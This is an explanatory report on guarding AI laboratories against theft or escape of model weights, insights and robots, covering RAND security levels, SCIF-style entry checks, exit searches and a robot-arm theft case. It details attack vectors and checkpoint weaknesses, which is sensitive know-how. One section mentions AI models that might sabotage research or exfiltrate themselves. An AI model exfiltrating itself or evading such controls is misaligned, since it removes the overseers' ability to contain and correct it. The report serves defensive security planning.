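# Guards, access controls and checkpoints against the theft or escape of experimental AI systems and robots

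## What laboratories guard, and the ways it can leave

AI laboratories guard physical objects, such as prototype chips, servers and robots, and computer files, the most valuable of which contain trained models. Door checks, exit searches, guards, network limits and staff vetting are all meant to prevent unauthorised removal. Unauthorised removal here means any departure of a model, drive, prototype or robot from where it is allowed to be, whether a person takes it or the system leaves by its own actions. There are no known public figures on how well guards at AI laboratories prevent this. Most of the hard evidence comes from nuclear plants, airports and other older guarded sites, which have tested their guards and investigated their failures.

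### Weights and algorithmic insights

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it learns in training. Running the model means putting text or images through a long series of calculations that use those numbers, so anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run it. The size of the file depends on how many parameters there are and how many bytes each one takes. One trillion parameters take up one terabyte at one byte each, or two terabytes if each is stored in two bytes for more precision. The research organisation RAND (2024) put the leading models of the day in the range of terabytes in its report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the source of much of the vocabulary used here.

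A terabyte is hard to send across a network unnoticed, and RAND treats the size of the weights as a help to the defender. Size helps much less against someone carrying the weights out of the building, because a portable drive smaller than a phone can hold the whole file.

Weights are worth stealing because a model costs far more to make than to run. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running such a model costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Those figures are from 2024, which is old in this field, but they show how large the gap is. To run stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights themselves. In *Security*, a 2025 conference talk,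 Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group on laboratory security called the SL5 Task Force, pointed out that a thief with the weights can also strip out whatever safety training the developer put in.

Laboratories also guard algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, separates these from weights because their theft has different consequences. Stolen weights give the thief one working model immediately, whereas a thief with a stolen insight must still train a model, but with enough chips, data and engineers can apply the insight to every model that follows. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen the method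 before its inventors published it could have improved any language model they were able to train.

A laboratory can keep weights on a few servers behind a few doors, but it cannot confine insights in the same way because people need them to do their jobs. Insights appear in source code, design documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, and some of the most important are very short. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, which is a problem for any laboratory that plans to protect only its few most valuable insights.

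### Objects, drives, copies and knowledge

Physical objects are the simplest things to remove. According to RAND, attackers broke into a data facility in Chicago, incapacitated the guard and took server equipment worth thousands of dollars. It was the fourth break-in there in two years. If a robot stores its model's weights on board, whoever takes the robot also takes the model. A mobile robot might also leave without anyone carrying it.

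A cheap storage drive may hold data worth a great deal. A thief stole a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee's laptop, which held personal records of 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. In 2017 an employee of London's Heathrow Airport dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street. It held patrol details, camera locations and plans for protecting the Queen. Neither device would have looked odd at an exit. RAND uses both cases to illustrate the wider problem of extra copies that the security team has forgotten or never knew about, such as backups, intermediate versions of a model left over from training, and files a researcher meant to delete. Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights were still sometimes stored on researchers' own laptops, though she expected laboratories to move them back into data centres.

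Data can also leave over a network. Security specialists call any unauthorised removal of data exfiltration. RAND notes that in 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, 38 times the size of the trillion-parameter file above, through a single access token with overly broad permissions. How long a deliberate transfer takes depends largely on the laboratory's egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave the network or on where it may go.

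Finally, people can carry knowledge out in their heads, or someone can record what they say and what is on their screens. Nobody can memorise a trillion numbers, so it is mainly insights that leave this way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list methods including shoulder surfing (reading a screen over someone's shoulder), surveillance inside and outside the building, and elicitation (skilfully drawing out more than a person meant to say). Experts at their workshop said that a transformative idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. According to RAND's 2024 report, laser microphones that could pick up conversation from as far as 1,600 feet date back to the Soviet Union in 1947.

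The faint sounds and radio signals that computers give off can also put weights at risk. Many specialists consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights this way, because the signals carry too little data, but a decryption key is small enough to leak. An attacker who captures the key still needs the encrypted file to read the weights.

### Why the copy is the hard case

If a laboratory's staff count its robots every evening, they will notice when one is stolen. An inventory won't reveal that someone has copied a model's weights, because the original file is still in place and unchanged. Staff can find that theft only in records of who opened the file and what crossed the network, provided that those records are kept and read.

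Recovery fails for a related reason. Once a file has reached a computer outside the laboratory's control, its holder can easily duplicate it, and there is no procedure for recalling every copy. The stolen Veterans Affairs laptop was eventually returned, with its data intact according to a newspaper headline that RAND cites, but if the thief had copied the disk and passed the copy on, someone else would still have had the data. If guards catch a person carrying a stolen drive before he plugs it in anywhere, they have recovered the model, but it is hard to be sure that he hasn't already done so.

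RAND wrote in 2024 that a model near the frontier of its day had already "irreversibly leaked" at least once, perhaps twice, citing press reports on a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. After a public leak or a deliberate public release of a model, guarding the remaining copies no longer prevents others from obtaining it.

So the guard's job depends on what is being guarded. If police stop a van carrying a stolen robot two streets away, they have undone the theft. Arresting someone a week after he uploaded a model punishes the theft and may deter the next one, but the model remains outside the laboratory's control.

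### Who might cause a removal

The potential threats are outside thieves, insiders (people with legitimate access who misuse it, willingly or under pressure), state intelligence services, and AI systems acting without permission. RAND sorts the human attackers by capability into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, defined by the attackers it should stop.

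| Class | People, time and budget for one operation | Typical examples | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise; several days; up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person; several weeks; up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals; several months; up to $1 million. Also insiders, with fewer resources but significant access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
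| OC4 | 100 people from several professions; a year; up to $10 million; state resources | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge; years; up to $1 billion; state resources built up over decades | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

RAND's security levels offer weaker assurance towards the top of the scale. An SL1 system can "likely thwart" amateurs, while SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system stops most top-priority state operations. The leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

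OC3 includes both criminal syndicates, which have to get past the guard, and disgruntled employees, who have valid badges. RAND groups them because a robust defence against either costs about the same, though it concedes that the measures overlap only in part. Because insiders are in OC3, a laboratory that fully meets SL2 has not planned for them at all, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level.

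Outsiders can mostly only guess where laboratories stand on the scale. Thiergart's own estimate in May 2025 was that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some much lower. RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. The experts it consulted disagreed about what the upper levels require. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

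The table has no row for an AI system that escapes on its own. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) treats models that may try to sabotage research or exfiltrate themselves as a distinct form of insider threat. The comparison makes sense because such a model already runs inside the perimeter and may hold permissions that an outside hacker would spend months trying to get. But badge checks and bag searches don't apply to a model, so the measures used against human insiders are only a partial guide. The standard, still a preliminary draft, contains no measures specific to misaligned AI, though it says that defences against states overlap substantially with what is needed. In her talk, Thiergart argued that containment could not hold a superintelligent system indefinitely and that its use was to buy time.

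### RAND's catalogue of attacks

RAND defines an attack vector as a technique that brings an attacker closer to reaching the weights or getting them out. Its 2024 report lists 38 vectors in nine categories. Five categories concern software and credentials: running unauthorised code, compromising logins, undermining the access control system, bypassing that system, and attacks specific to AI. The other four are unusual access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical access, supply chains, and human intelligence, which targets people. A real operation would usually chain several vectors.

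RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed an attack vector if there was evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several of them testified to cases that were not public. Experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker. According to RAND's announcement of the report (RAND, 2024), for example, an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, and the most capable state more than 80 per cent. The scores are judgements, not measured success rates, and they assume a victim with only basic, widely available protection. The experts differed far more over physical and human attacks, which guards and vetting have to deal with, than over ordinary hacking.

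The physical category has seven vectors:

- **Direct access to sensitive systems.** Attackers posing as overnight janitors put keystroke recorders on computers at the London offices of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank.
- **Planted devices.** An attacker leaves a USB stick in the car park and waits for someone to plug it in.
- **Access to devices elsewhere,** in homes, hotel rooms or airports.
- **Evasion of locks, cameras and alarms.** Researchers at the security firm F-Secure found a flaw in one company's hotel locks that let them make master keys.
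- **Penetration of protected hardware,** for example by freezing memory chips to read the keys left in them.
- **Armed break-in,** as in Chicago.
- **Military takeover.** On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country.

Several of these attacks involve bringing something in and taking nothing out, so a checkpoint (a point where someone stops and checks a person, object or data transfer) that only searches people as they leave would miss the janitor with the keystroke recorder. Even if a machine is encrypted, an intruder who has a minute alone with it can leave behind a device that waits for a legitimate user to unlock the machine. RAND mentions a USB cable, sold for $180, with a hidden chip that gives remote control.

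Human intelligence attacks, which work through people, take five forms. The first three are bribes and cooperation, extortion, and candidate placement, in which a state trains someone to get hired. The fourth is an organisational leverage attack, which puts pressure on the company itself, for example through an investor who arranges a partnership that comes with access. The fifth is access that some or all of the company's own executives approve, often in secret.

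Recruiting an employee is easier than people tend to imagine, according to RAND. The recruiter can pretend to be anyone and fit the story to the target, rather than offer cash as a foreign agent, which a loyal employee would report. An employee who thinks AI is moving too fast might hear about a scheme to slow it down. Another might do a small favour, such as copying one file, and learn afterwards that it was a serious breach and that he will be exposed unless he does more.

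Several later documents build on this framework. The draft SL5 Standard (March 2026) sets specific controls for the top level, starting with those that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. The July 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extends the method to algorithmic insights, with 44 attack vectors and a parallel scale of five insight security levels. In August 2026 RAND published a report on SL3, the level that covers criminal syndicates and insiders. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published the same month, proposes a design for SL5 facilities that run trained models.

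### Detect, delay, respond

Any guarded site has to detect a removal while it is under way, delay it, and respond before it is complete. Sensors, searches and attentive colleagues detect the removal. Walls, locks and the weight of the object delay it. Guards respond, as does anyone else with the power to stop it.

A barrier gives guards time to respond only if the intruder is detected before he gets through it. A vault door that takes an hour to drill through gives them an hour if an alarm goes off when the drilling starts, but no time if it goes off only when the door opens. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues call for layers of control outside the most sensitive area, so that staff have a better chance of noticing an intruder before he reaches it. The guards will then arrive in time if they need fewer minutes to get there than the intruder needs to finish.

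Stopping a copy from leaving over a network also requires detection, delay and response. An alert on unusual traffic detects the transfer, a limit on outbound data slows it, and someone with the authority to cut the connection must be available to respond to the alert, even at three in the morning.

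## How people are checked on the way in and out

Someone who steals a drive from a laboratory probably entered with a valid badge, so door checks have to cover people leaving as well as entering. Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard takes most of its rules for doors and rooms from ICD 705, a US directive on sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms where officials handle intelligence secrets. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the practical details, from plasterboard to visitor logs.

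The rules are easiest to understand by following two people through an imaginary laboratory that applies them. One is a researcher who works there, and the other is a technician who has come to repair a cooling unit.

### Red Zones and Black Zones

The draft standard divides a site into Red Zones, where staff may process or store protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to it. One building can contain both, such as Red offices and a Black canteen. A room with a connection to protected information has to be in a Red Zone even if the files are stored elsewhere, so the rule covers a desk in a San Francisco office with a terminal linked to a distant data centre.

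Each Red Zone must be fully enclosed, with no gaps in the walls, floor or ceiling, including where pipes and cables pass through. It has no windows unless safety codes require them, and those must be shielded and unable to open. The walls also muffle speech. At the lower of the two permitted ratings, someone outside can faintly hear loud speech but can't understand it. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center says its acoustic rules are meant to prevent accidental overhearing, not deliberate interception with listening equipment.

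The suggested standard wall is three layers of plasterboard on metal or wooden studs. The specification adds steel mesh or plywood where staff leave secret material out of its safes ("open storage") and the site has no outer layers of security. Plasterboard won't delay someone with a saw for long, so the design depends on alarms and outer layers to warn the guards.

A government accrediting official decides whether a finished intelligence room passes, and the directive *ICD 705 SCIFs* requires a different official to grant any waivers from the rules. In the SL5 draft, the laboratory's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the room, and that person works for the company that would bear the cost of a failed inspection. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

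### The fence and the front desk

The researcher's first check is at the outer perimeter, one of the layers of control that the SL5 draft calls for around a Red Zone. The layers may include fencing, controls at the building entrance and controlled areas around the zone. Such layers are compulsory for a SCIF abroad but optional for one inside the United States, where a single layer is enough to qualify, such as a fenced compound with a controlled gate or alarmed offices around the room.

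If the accrediting official agrees, guards at a SCIF with outer layers may also take up to 15 minutes to answer an alarm. The SL5 draft allows them 5 minutes where material is left in the open and 15 where staff lock it in approved containers. Staff can't lock away a running server overnight, so 5 minutes looks right for a data centre. The longer limit makes sense only if somebody is watching the outer layer.

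At the gate, a guard compares the researcher's face with her badge photograph, or her car with a list. This is the weakest identity check of the day, because guards get used to familiar cars and an intruder can follow one through before the barrier drops. The check is useful mainly because it forces strangers to stop and talk to someone.

The technician has to stop at reception and show government-issued identification. Under the National Counterintelligence and Security Center specification, the visitor log records his full name, organisation, citizenship, purpose, contact person, and the date and time, and the site keeps the entry for two years. Staff at an intelligence site would then look up his clearance in a shared government database called Scattered Castles. The SL5 draft replaces government clearances with the laboratory's own vetting tiers, so the receptionist needs some other record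 to check him against, such as an appointment his host made.

A passport can confirm a repair technician's name, but not that the cooling unit he says he has come to fix is broken. The attackers who posed as janitors at a London bank needed a plausible reason to be there more than a false name. To check the technician's story, the receptionist has to call the host and the repair company, using a company number already on file because an accomplice may answer the one on the technician's paperwork. This step usually fails because the visitor is friendly, the host is in a meeting and there is a queue.

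Staff may admit a visitor who fails the clearance check to a SCIF under escort, provided they keep classified material and conversation away from him. The escort is then responsible for stopping him if he tries to gain access to either.

### Badge, PIN and fingerprint

The researcher must pass an identity check at the door of the Red Zone. Ideally, according to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, a cleared colleague at the entrance recognises her. This works for a team of twenty but not for a company of 3,000, which can instead use an automated system that checks two of the following: a badge, a PIN of at least four random digits, and a biometric such as a fingerprint or iris scan. The system compares them with its list of enrolled people and the areas each may enter.

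Thiergart and colleagues require more than one factor at every Red Zone entrance and expect the entrance as a whole to stop people sharing credentials. That expectation is realistic only if one factor is part of the body, such as a fingerprint, which is harder to lend than a badge or a PIN. A badge and a PIN together satisfy the rule, but if a researcher lends both to a colleague who left his badge at home, the system admits him and records that she came in. The PIN does protect against a thief who finds her badge, since each guess at a four-digit number has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

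Identity checks such as fingerprint scans, even in combination, can't stop someone who should have been removed from the access list, because that person really is the one listed. When someone resigns, changes jobs or loses approval, the specification requires the site to withdraw access, and to change any lock combinations the person knew unless other controls keep them from the lock. This depends on somebody telling the badge office. Transfers are easier to miss than dismissals, because the person still works in the building and needs a badge for the front door. Contractors' departures are even easier to miss, since their own employer may be the only one who knows they have left. The remedy is for someone to regularly compare the list with the payroll and the contractors' current rosters, and remove the names that don't match.

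### How often a fingerprint scanner lets in a stranger

Suppose a fingerprint scanner wrongly matches 1 stranger in 100,000 when it compares one finger with one stored print. The door's security depends on how many stored prints the scanner compares each finger with.

If a stranger presents a stolen badge at a fingerprint scanner, the system compares his finger only with the badge holder's print, and his chance of getting in is 0.001 per cent. Engineers call this verification. If there is no badge, the system has to compare his finger with every print on file, which engineers call identification, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. With 3,000 enrolled staff, the chance that the system correctly rejects him every time is 0.99999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, or about 97 per cent. The other 3 per cent of the time, it opens the door and logs him as a member of staff.

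The calculation treats the comparisons as independent and assumes one stored print per person. Under these assumptions, a stranger who tries all ten fingers has about a 26 per cent chance of getting in at the searching scanner and a 0.01 per cent chance at the scanner that checks only the badge holder's print. So it matters a good deal whether the system locks after two or three failures.

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center allows an automated entry system to admit no more than 1 unauthorised person in 10,000. If the scanner in the example were the only check on the door, it would easily meet that limit when comparing one print, reach it when searching about ten, and exceed it by a factor of roughly 300 when searching 3,000. A scanner would need a false-match rate near 1 in 30 million to search 3,000 prints within the limit, so it is much easier to ask for the badge first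 and compare one print.

The specification also limits wrongful rejections of people who should get in to 1 in 1,000. If 3,000 staff each enter twice a day, that still allows up to six wrongful rejections a day. Each rejected person truthfully tells the guard that the scanner is wrong, and the guard can hear this more than a hundred times a month. An impostor can say the same thing, so security depends on how the guard responds, and he needs the enrolled photograph and a manager he can call.

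Manufacturers certify these error rates in writing. The rates describe one person standing at one scanner, and don't count whoever slips through behind him.

### The vestibule

Following an authorised person through a door without being checked is called tailgating. Carrying a large box is often enough to manage it. The specification makes anyone who lets another person into a SCIF responsible for verifying that person's access, but most people would rather hold the door for a colleague with his arms full than ask him to put the box down and prove he has access.

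An access control vestibule, or mantrap, is a small space with two doors that never open at the same time. In a typical arrangement, a researcher opens the outer door with her badge and it locks behind her. She puts her finger on a scanner, a sensor confirms that she is alone, and the inner door opens. If any check fails, she waits between the doors until a guard resolves the problem. Thiergart and colleagues require vestibules with interlocking doors and anti-tailgating sensors at every Red Zone entrance and exit. The interlock can be automatic, or a guard can control how many people enter the space.

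If each passage through a vestibule takes 20 seconds, one vestibule admits 180 people an hour, so a laboratory where 300 researchers arrive between nine and ten needs two. If it builds too few, a queue will form every morning, and staff will be tempted to switch off the interlock until the queue clears.

An intruder may also find another way in. Server racks don't fit through a space built for one person, so a data centre needs a larger door somewhere. When staff have to keep a SCIF door open, a cleared person must watch it the whole time. Fire exits can't have vestibules that trap people in a fire, so the National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires emergency-only doors to have alarms, round-the-clock monitoring and no means of entry from outside. Someone inside can still push one open and hand a bag to a friend, and the alarm then helps only if a guard reaches the door quickly.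 Some entrances also have a button that overrides the badge system. The specification requires this button to be inside the room, where whoever presses it can see who is coming in.

### Phones

Both people give up their phones before they reach the inner door. *Secure Design Insight* (2025), a guide from the architecture firm Emersion Design, describes the usual arrangement as a vestibule outside the secure area with lockers for personal devices.

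The specification sorts devices by risk. Calculators and receive-only pagers are low risk because they can't record or transmit. Voice-only mobile phones are medium risk. Smartphones and anything with Bluetooth are high risk. Inside the United States, officials can admit a riskier device if they first reduce its risk to low, and they may keep a register of serial numbers for guards to check devices against. If someone takes an approved device abroad and loses control of it, even by leaving it in a hotel room for an hour, it can't come back in.

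Thiergart and colleagues go further and ban all wireless devices from Red Zones. A flat ban is easier for a guard to apply, but it also excludes wireless hearing aids and insulin pumps. For intelligence rooms, medical devices are reviewed separately.

The check at the lockers depends mostly on trust. A researcher who wants to photograph a design document can put one phone in the locker and hide another in her sock. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center lists electronic equipment that detects phones and transmitters as optional for SCIFs. This equipment picks up radio signals, so it can't detect a phone that is switched off, and somebody would have to search the researcher to find it.

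### Working alone or with an escort

Inside the Red Zone, the technician needs an escort, as do many of the laboratory's own staff. Under the SL5 draft, only people in the highest of five vetting tiers may enter unescorted, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Someone from that tier must continuously escort everyone else, including staff in the second-highest tier, and log what they do.

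Taken literally, this rule would require a researcher below the top tier to have someone supervising her at her desk all day, because every terminal on the protected network has to be in a Red Zone. A laboratory could avoid that by putting most of its researchers in the top tier, but this would defeat much of the purpose of a tier meant for a few custodians of the weights. Perhaps the rule is meant for server rooms rather than offices. If so, a later version of the draft should make that clear.

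The technician's escort has the simpler task of watching him. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires escorts to be briefed first and to keep uncleared visitors under observation at all times. It also requires lights, signs or some other warning that a visitor is present, so that people can clear their screens. The site's security officer decides the ratio of escorts to visitors case by case.

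Escorts tend to fail in ordinary ways. An escort may answer email while a technician spends two hours behind a rack, or be unable to watch both technicians when one goes to the toilet. Even an attentive escort who knows nothing about cooling units may mistake the planting of a device for a repair. The specification therefore requires an escort with technical knowledge for people who install or maintain telecommunications equipment in a SCIF. There is a good case for requiring the same for anyone who opens a panel in a room full of AI servers.

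These checks are looser in emergencies. Fire crews and paramedics may enter a SCIF at once, escorted as far as is practical, and sign a statement afterwards if they have seen anything secret. This exception is sensible, but it means that someone can use a false fire alarm to get in.

### The way out

When the technician leaves, he hands back his visitor's badge and the receptionist completes his entry in the log. The receptionist has to count the entries to find out whether any visitors are still inside. If twelve signed in and eleven signed out, one is still in the building.

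Researchers also leave through a vestibule, which gives the laboratory a record of who is in the building. The system can then refuse a badge that is scanned for entry twice without an exit scan in between. Either its owner followed someone else out without scanning it, or two people are sharing it, and both are worth asking about. The exit vestibule does not check what people are carrying.

Existing rules are less demanding about what people carry out than about who gets in. For model weights, RAND lists two physical controls, which are limiting entry to authorised staff and using badges, guards and surveillance to control access. Under the National Counterintelligence and Security Center specification, visitors, occupants and their possessions "may be subject to" inspection, to deter people from removing secrets or bringing in prohibited items. The site writes the procedure and the accrediting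 official approves it. A SCIF has to control storage media at its doors, but a site could satisfy the rule on searches with occasional, cursory bag checks.

At sites with exit searches, guards compare what each person is carrying with what that person has permission to take. Without a list of permitted items, a guard can only look for things that seem odd, and a USB stick doesn't seem odd. Guards also have to search people they greet every day, some of them far senior to them. A machine that picks one person in twenty at random spares the guard from having to accuse anybody, but the other nineteen leave without being searched.

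The last person to leave a SCIF sets the alarm, and the system records who it was. That person must also close a combination lock, because the specification doesn't allow a badge system to secure an empty room.

### What AI companies are known to do

Much of what is publicly known about door checks at AI companies concerns OpenAI and comes from a July 2025 *Financial Times* report. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), the newspaper relied on several unnamed people close to the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying* lists biometric access controls and stricter entry rules at data centres among the newspaper's findings. Maginative's summary, *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, adds that staff have to scan a fingerprint to enter certain areas of the offices.

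The Decoder reports that OpenAI described the changes, which included fingerprint scanners, as part of a broader investment in security and not a response to any particular incident. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* repeats a different account from a person close to the company's security team, who said it became "much more rigorous" after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek allegedly used OpenAI's models to train its own. Both accounts could be partly true. But the alleged copying was distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. A developer can do this remotely as an ordinary customer, so fingerprint scanners would not prevent it. If the DeepSeek episode led OpenAI to install the scanners, it did so by making the company more worried about security in general.

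The San Francisco Standard's *The weird vibe at OpenAI’s office, where secret security guards roam* describes a reporter's visit to the outside of the company's San Francisco office in June 2024. He found a fence, a gate and several watchful men in plain clothes, some with earpieces, who would not say whether they were guards. One said he worked in building maintenance. The staff badges showed only a photograph and a first name, so a stranger who found one could not tell which door it opened, but employees still wore them on their hips as they left. The reporter saw only the outside, so he could not observe how the company checked people once they were through the gate.

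There is even less information about other companies. Thiergart and colleagues thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former security chief of Google DeepMind for their contributions, but add that being listed doesn't imply endorsement of the whole document. It also doesn't show that any of those companies has built a Red Zone. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology's page about the group behind the draft, puts current best practice at leading AI organisations below SL5.

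### Secure reading rooms for outside auditors

Outside auditors pose a problem because they need access to the model that the checks protect. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, from Palisade Research and the University of Oxford, propose having them examine it in a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility). The auditor hands over her phone and belongings at the door and then works freely with the model inside. The room blocks sound and radio signals, armed guards protect it, and staff regularly inspect it for devices left behind.

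They argue that a laboratory can keep its weights safe by letting auditors only send the model questions and read its answers, but that this is too shallow for a good audit and nearly useless for interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings. If the laboratory sends auditors the weights instead, the weights may leak. They cite the 2024 Mistral leak, which reportedly came through an employee of another company that had received a copy. In a reading room, the auditor gets full access to the weights while the copy stays in the room.

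Neither the leak of Mistral's model nor the earlier leak of Meta's LLaMA came from an audit. Mistral had shared its model with business partners for product development, and Meta was releasing LLaMA to researchers. The leaks show that a laboratory loses control of weights it hands to outsiders, but they aren't evidence that auditors are especially careless.

One objection to such rooms is that they slow people down. Volkov and colleagues believe the rooms could easily be worthwhile if they were in AI hubs and universities, some of which already have SCIFs. But they don't settle how much productivity an auditor would lose, and mention 20 per cent, a factor of two and a factor of ten as possibilities. An auditor with twenty working days before a model's release would get sixteen days' work done at a 20 per cent loss, but only two at a factor of ten.

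The objection is stronger for a laboratory's own researchers, who would work under these conditions every day for years. OpenAI's staff complained about a related measure, the rules on who could know about which project. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the *Financial Times*, according to Maginative. Maginative adds that the company has since refined its approach. For an audit of a few weeks, getting any access to the weights seems worth the inconvenience, unless the loss really is close to a factor of ten.

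A reading room also needs a lot of computing power, either inside it or connected by cable. If it's connected by cable, the SL5 draft would treat both ends as Red Zones and limit what could cross. The auditor also has to take her findings out of the room, so somebody must first check her notes for secrets. If that person works for the laboratory, the company sees the findings before anyone else does.

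Volkov and colleagues also suggest a milder version, a locked-down laptop with no USB port, printer or external display that only connects to the company's research system. The auditor could work from her own office and would see only what fits on a screen, so copying out a terabyte of weights would take her far too long. But she would still have her phone and could photograph the screen.

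## Keeping robots, prototypes and drives from leaving

Exit searches work only if guards know what each person may take out. When a guard misses something, someone else needs a way to notice it is missing. Laboratories handle both problems with property control, which is mostly lists, labels and signatures.

### Registers, tags and passes

An asset register lists every object worth tracking, with its serial number, its usual place and the person responsible for it. The register helps only if someone regularly checks it against what is on the shelves. If staff count the prototype boards on the first of each month, a thief who takes one on the second has four weeks before anyone looks for it, and if he returns it on the twentieth, the monthly counts will miss the theft. This matters for parts whose value lies in their design, because a thief needs them only long enough to measure and photograph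 them.

Passive radio tags can be used to detect objects being carried out. The tags have no battery. A reader beside the exit powers each tag by radio, reads its number and sounds an alarm if the number isn't on the list of items cleared to leave. A thief can peel the tag off or put the object in a foil-lined bag, because metal blocks the signal. The readers therefore mostly catch people who take something out by mistake. This is still useful because it leaves guards with fewer innocent cases to sort out.

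Anyone taking an object off site for a good reason should have a removal pass. The pass lists the serial number, the carrier, the destination and the return date, and someone other than the carrier signs it, so a thief has to recruit or fool a second person. The system fails when a busy manager signs a stack of blank passes, or when the guard reads the pass without checking the serial number on the object. Someone also has to follow up on overdue items, because otherwise a person could use a one-week pass to take an item and never return it.

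The laboratory can also send drives in a sealed case. Two people pack it, close it with a numbered seal and send the number separately to the recipient. The recipient can then tell if somebody has opened the case on the way, though the seal won't keep anyone out. The second person has to watch the packing, because the seal won't reveal whether the wrong drive went in.

All these measures depend on the laboratory knowing that the object exists. A microSD card measures 15 by 11 millimetres and is about a millimetre thick. The largest on sale hold two terabytes, enough for the trillion-parameter model from the start of this report, even at two bytes per parameter. An employee could buy a card in a shop and carry it in and out without it appearing on any register, and an ordinary bag search is unlikely to find it.

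Preventing someone from copying model weights onto a memory card is easier than finding the card at the exit. Copying one terabyte at a steady 100 megabytes a second takes nearly three hours and requires a computer with access to the weights and a working port. The laboratory can block the ports or restrict them to registered, encrypted drives.

### Drives that are supposed to be dead

Old drives eventually leave every laboratory, and deleting their files first isn't enough, because deletion usually removes only the record of where a file is stored. Overwriting the whole disk works well on magnetic drives but less reliably on solid-state drives, which spread wear by moving data between memory cells and can leave old copies where the computer can't reach them.

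If the laboratory encrypted a drive from its first day, staff can make everything on it unreadable in seconds by destroying the key, provided no copy of the key survives. Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, revised in 2025, allows this method under certain conditions. Otherwise, staff can shred the drive, but the pieces have to be small because someone can still read a memory chip that comes through whole. For solid-state drives that held classified data, the US National Security Agency requires pieces no larger than two millimetres.

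An employee can steal a drive by recording it as shredded and taking it home, because nobody looks for a drive that the destruction log lists as destroyed. The log therefore needs as much care as the shredder. A second person should read each serial number from the drive at the shredder, not copy it from the collection list.

Morgan Stanley's brokerage business hired a moving company with no experience of destroying data to dispose of its old drives. No one had to get past a guard to remove them, because the brokerage had asked for them to be taken away. The company sold thousands of devices, some of which still held customers' unencrypted records and ended up on an internet auction site. The US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the brokerage $35 million in 2022.

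### The arm of T-Mobile's robot

The US phone company T-Mobile began building a robot called Tappy in about 2006 at its headquarters in Bellevue, Washington. Tappy taps the screens of new phones as a customer would, to find faults before the phones go on sale. The Chinese manufacturer Huawei, which supplied phones to T-Mobile, was building its own testing robot. In 2012 it asked to buy or license Tappy, and T-Mobile refused. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2019) describes what prosecutors allege happened next, identifying the engineers only by initials.

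T-Mobile kept Tappy, its phone-testing robot, in a laboratory with cameras and special badges, and a guard worked at the building's front desk. T-Mobile approved and trained a few engineers from each supplier, let them in only to test phones due for release, and made their employers promise that nobody would photograph the robot. Huawei's engineers were using the laboratory by September 2012. In November one of them, A.X., emailed to China photographs he had taken inside. Banning phones from the laboratory would have been hard because engineers went there to test them.

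Huawei's staff asked so many questions about the robot that T-Mobile complained and threatened to end their access. T-Mobile also put a camera in the robot laboratory. The camera seems to have deterred at least one person, a Huawei employee in the United States who cited it in April 2013 when he told headquarters that he could send nothing more. He suggested that headquarters send its own engineer.

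The engineer, F.W., had no permission to enter. On 13 May, A.X. and a colleague used their badges to let him in. A T-Mobile employee noticed him and told him to leave. The next day A.X. let him in again, and he photographed the robot before an employee threw him out. The badge system allowed him in on both days because the badges were valid, but employees who knew who belonged in the room caught him each time.

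T-Mobile then took back Huawei's badges. It made an exception for A.X., who had let F.W. in on both days, so that he could finish testing certain phones. On 29 May an engineer in China asked him for the diameter of the tip of Tappy's arm. Later that day A.X. badged in, put one of the robot's arms in his laptop bag and left with it. The indictment doesn't mention anyone checking the bag.

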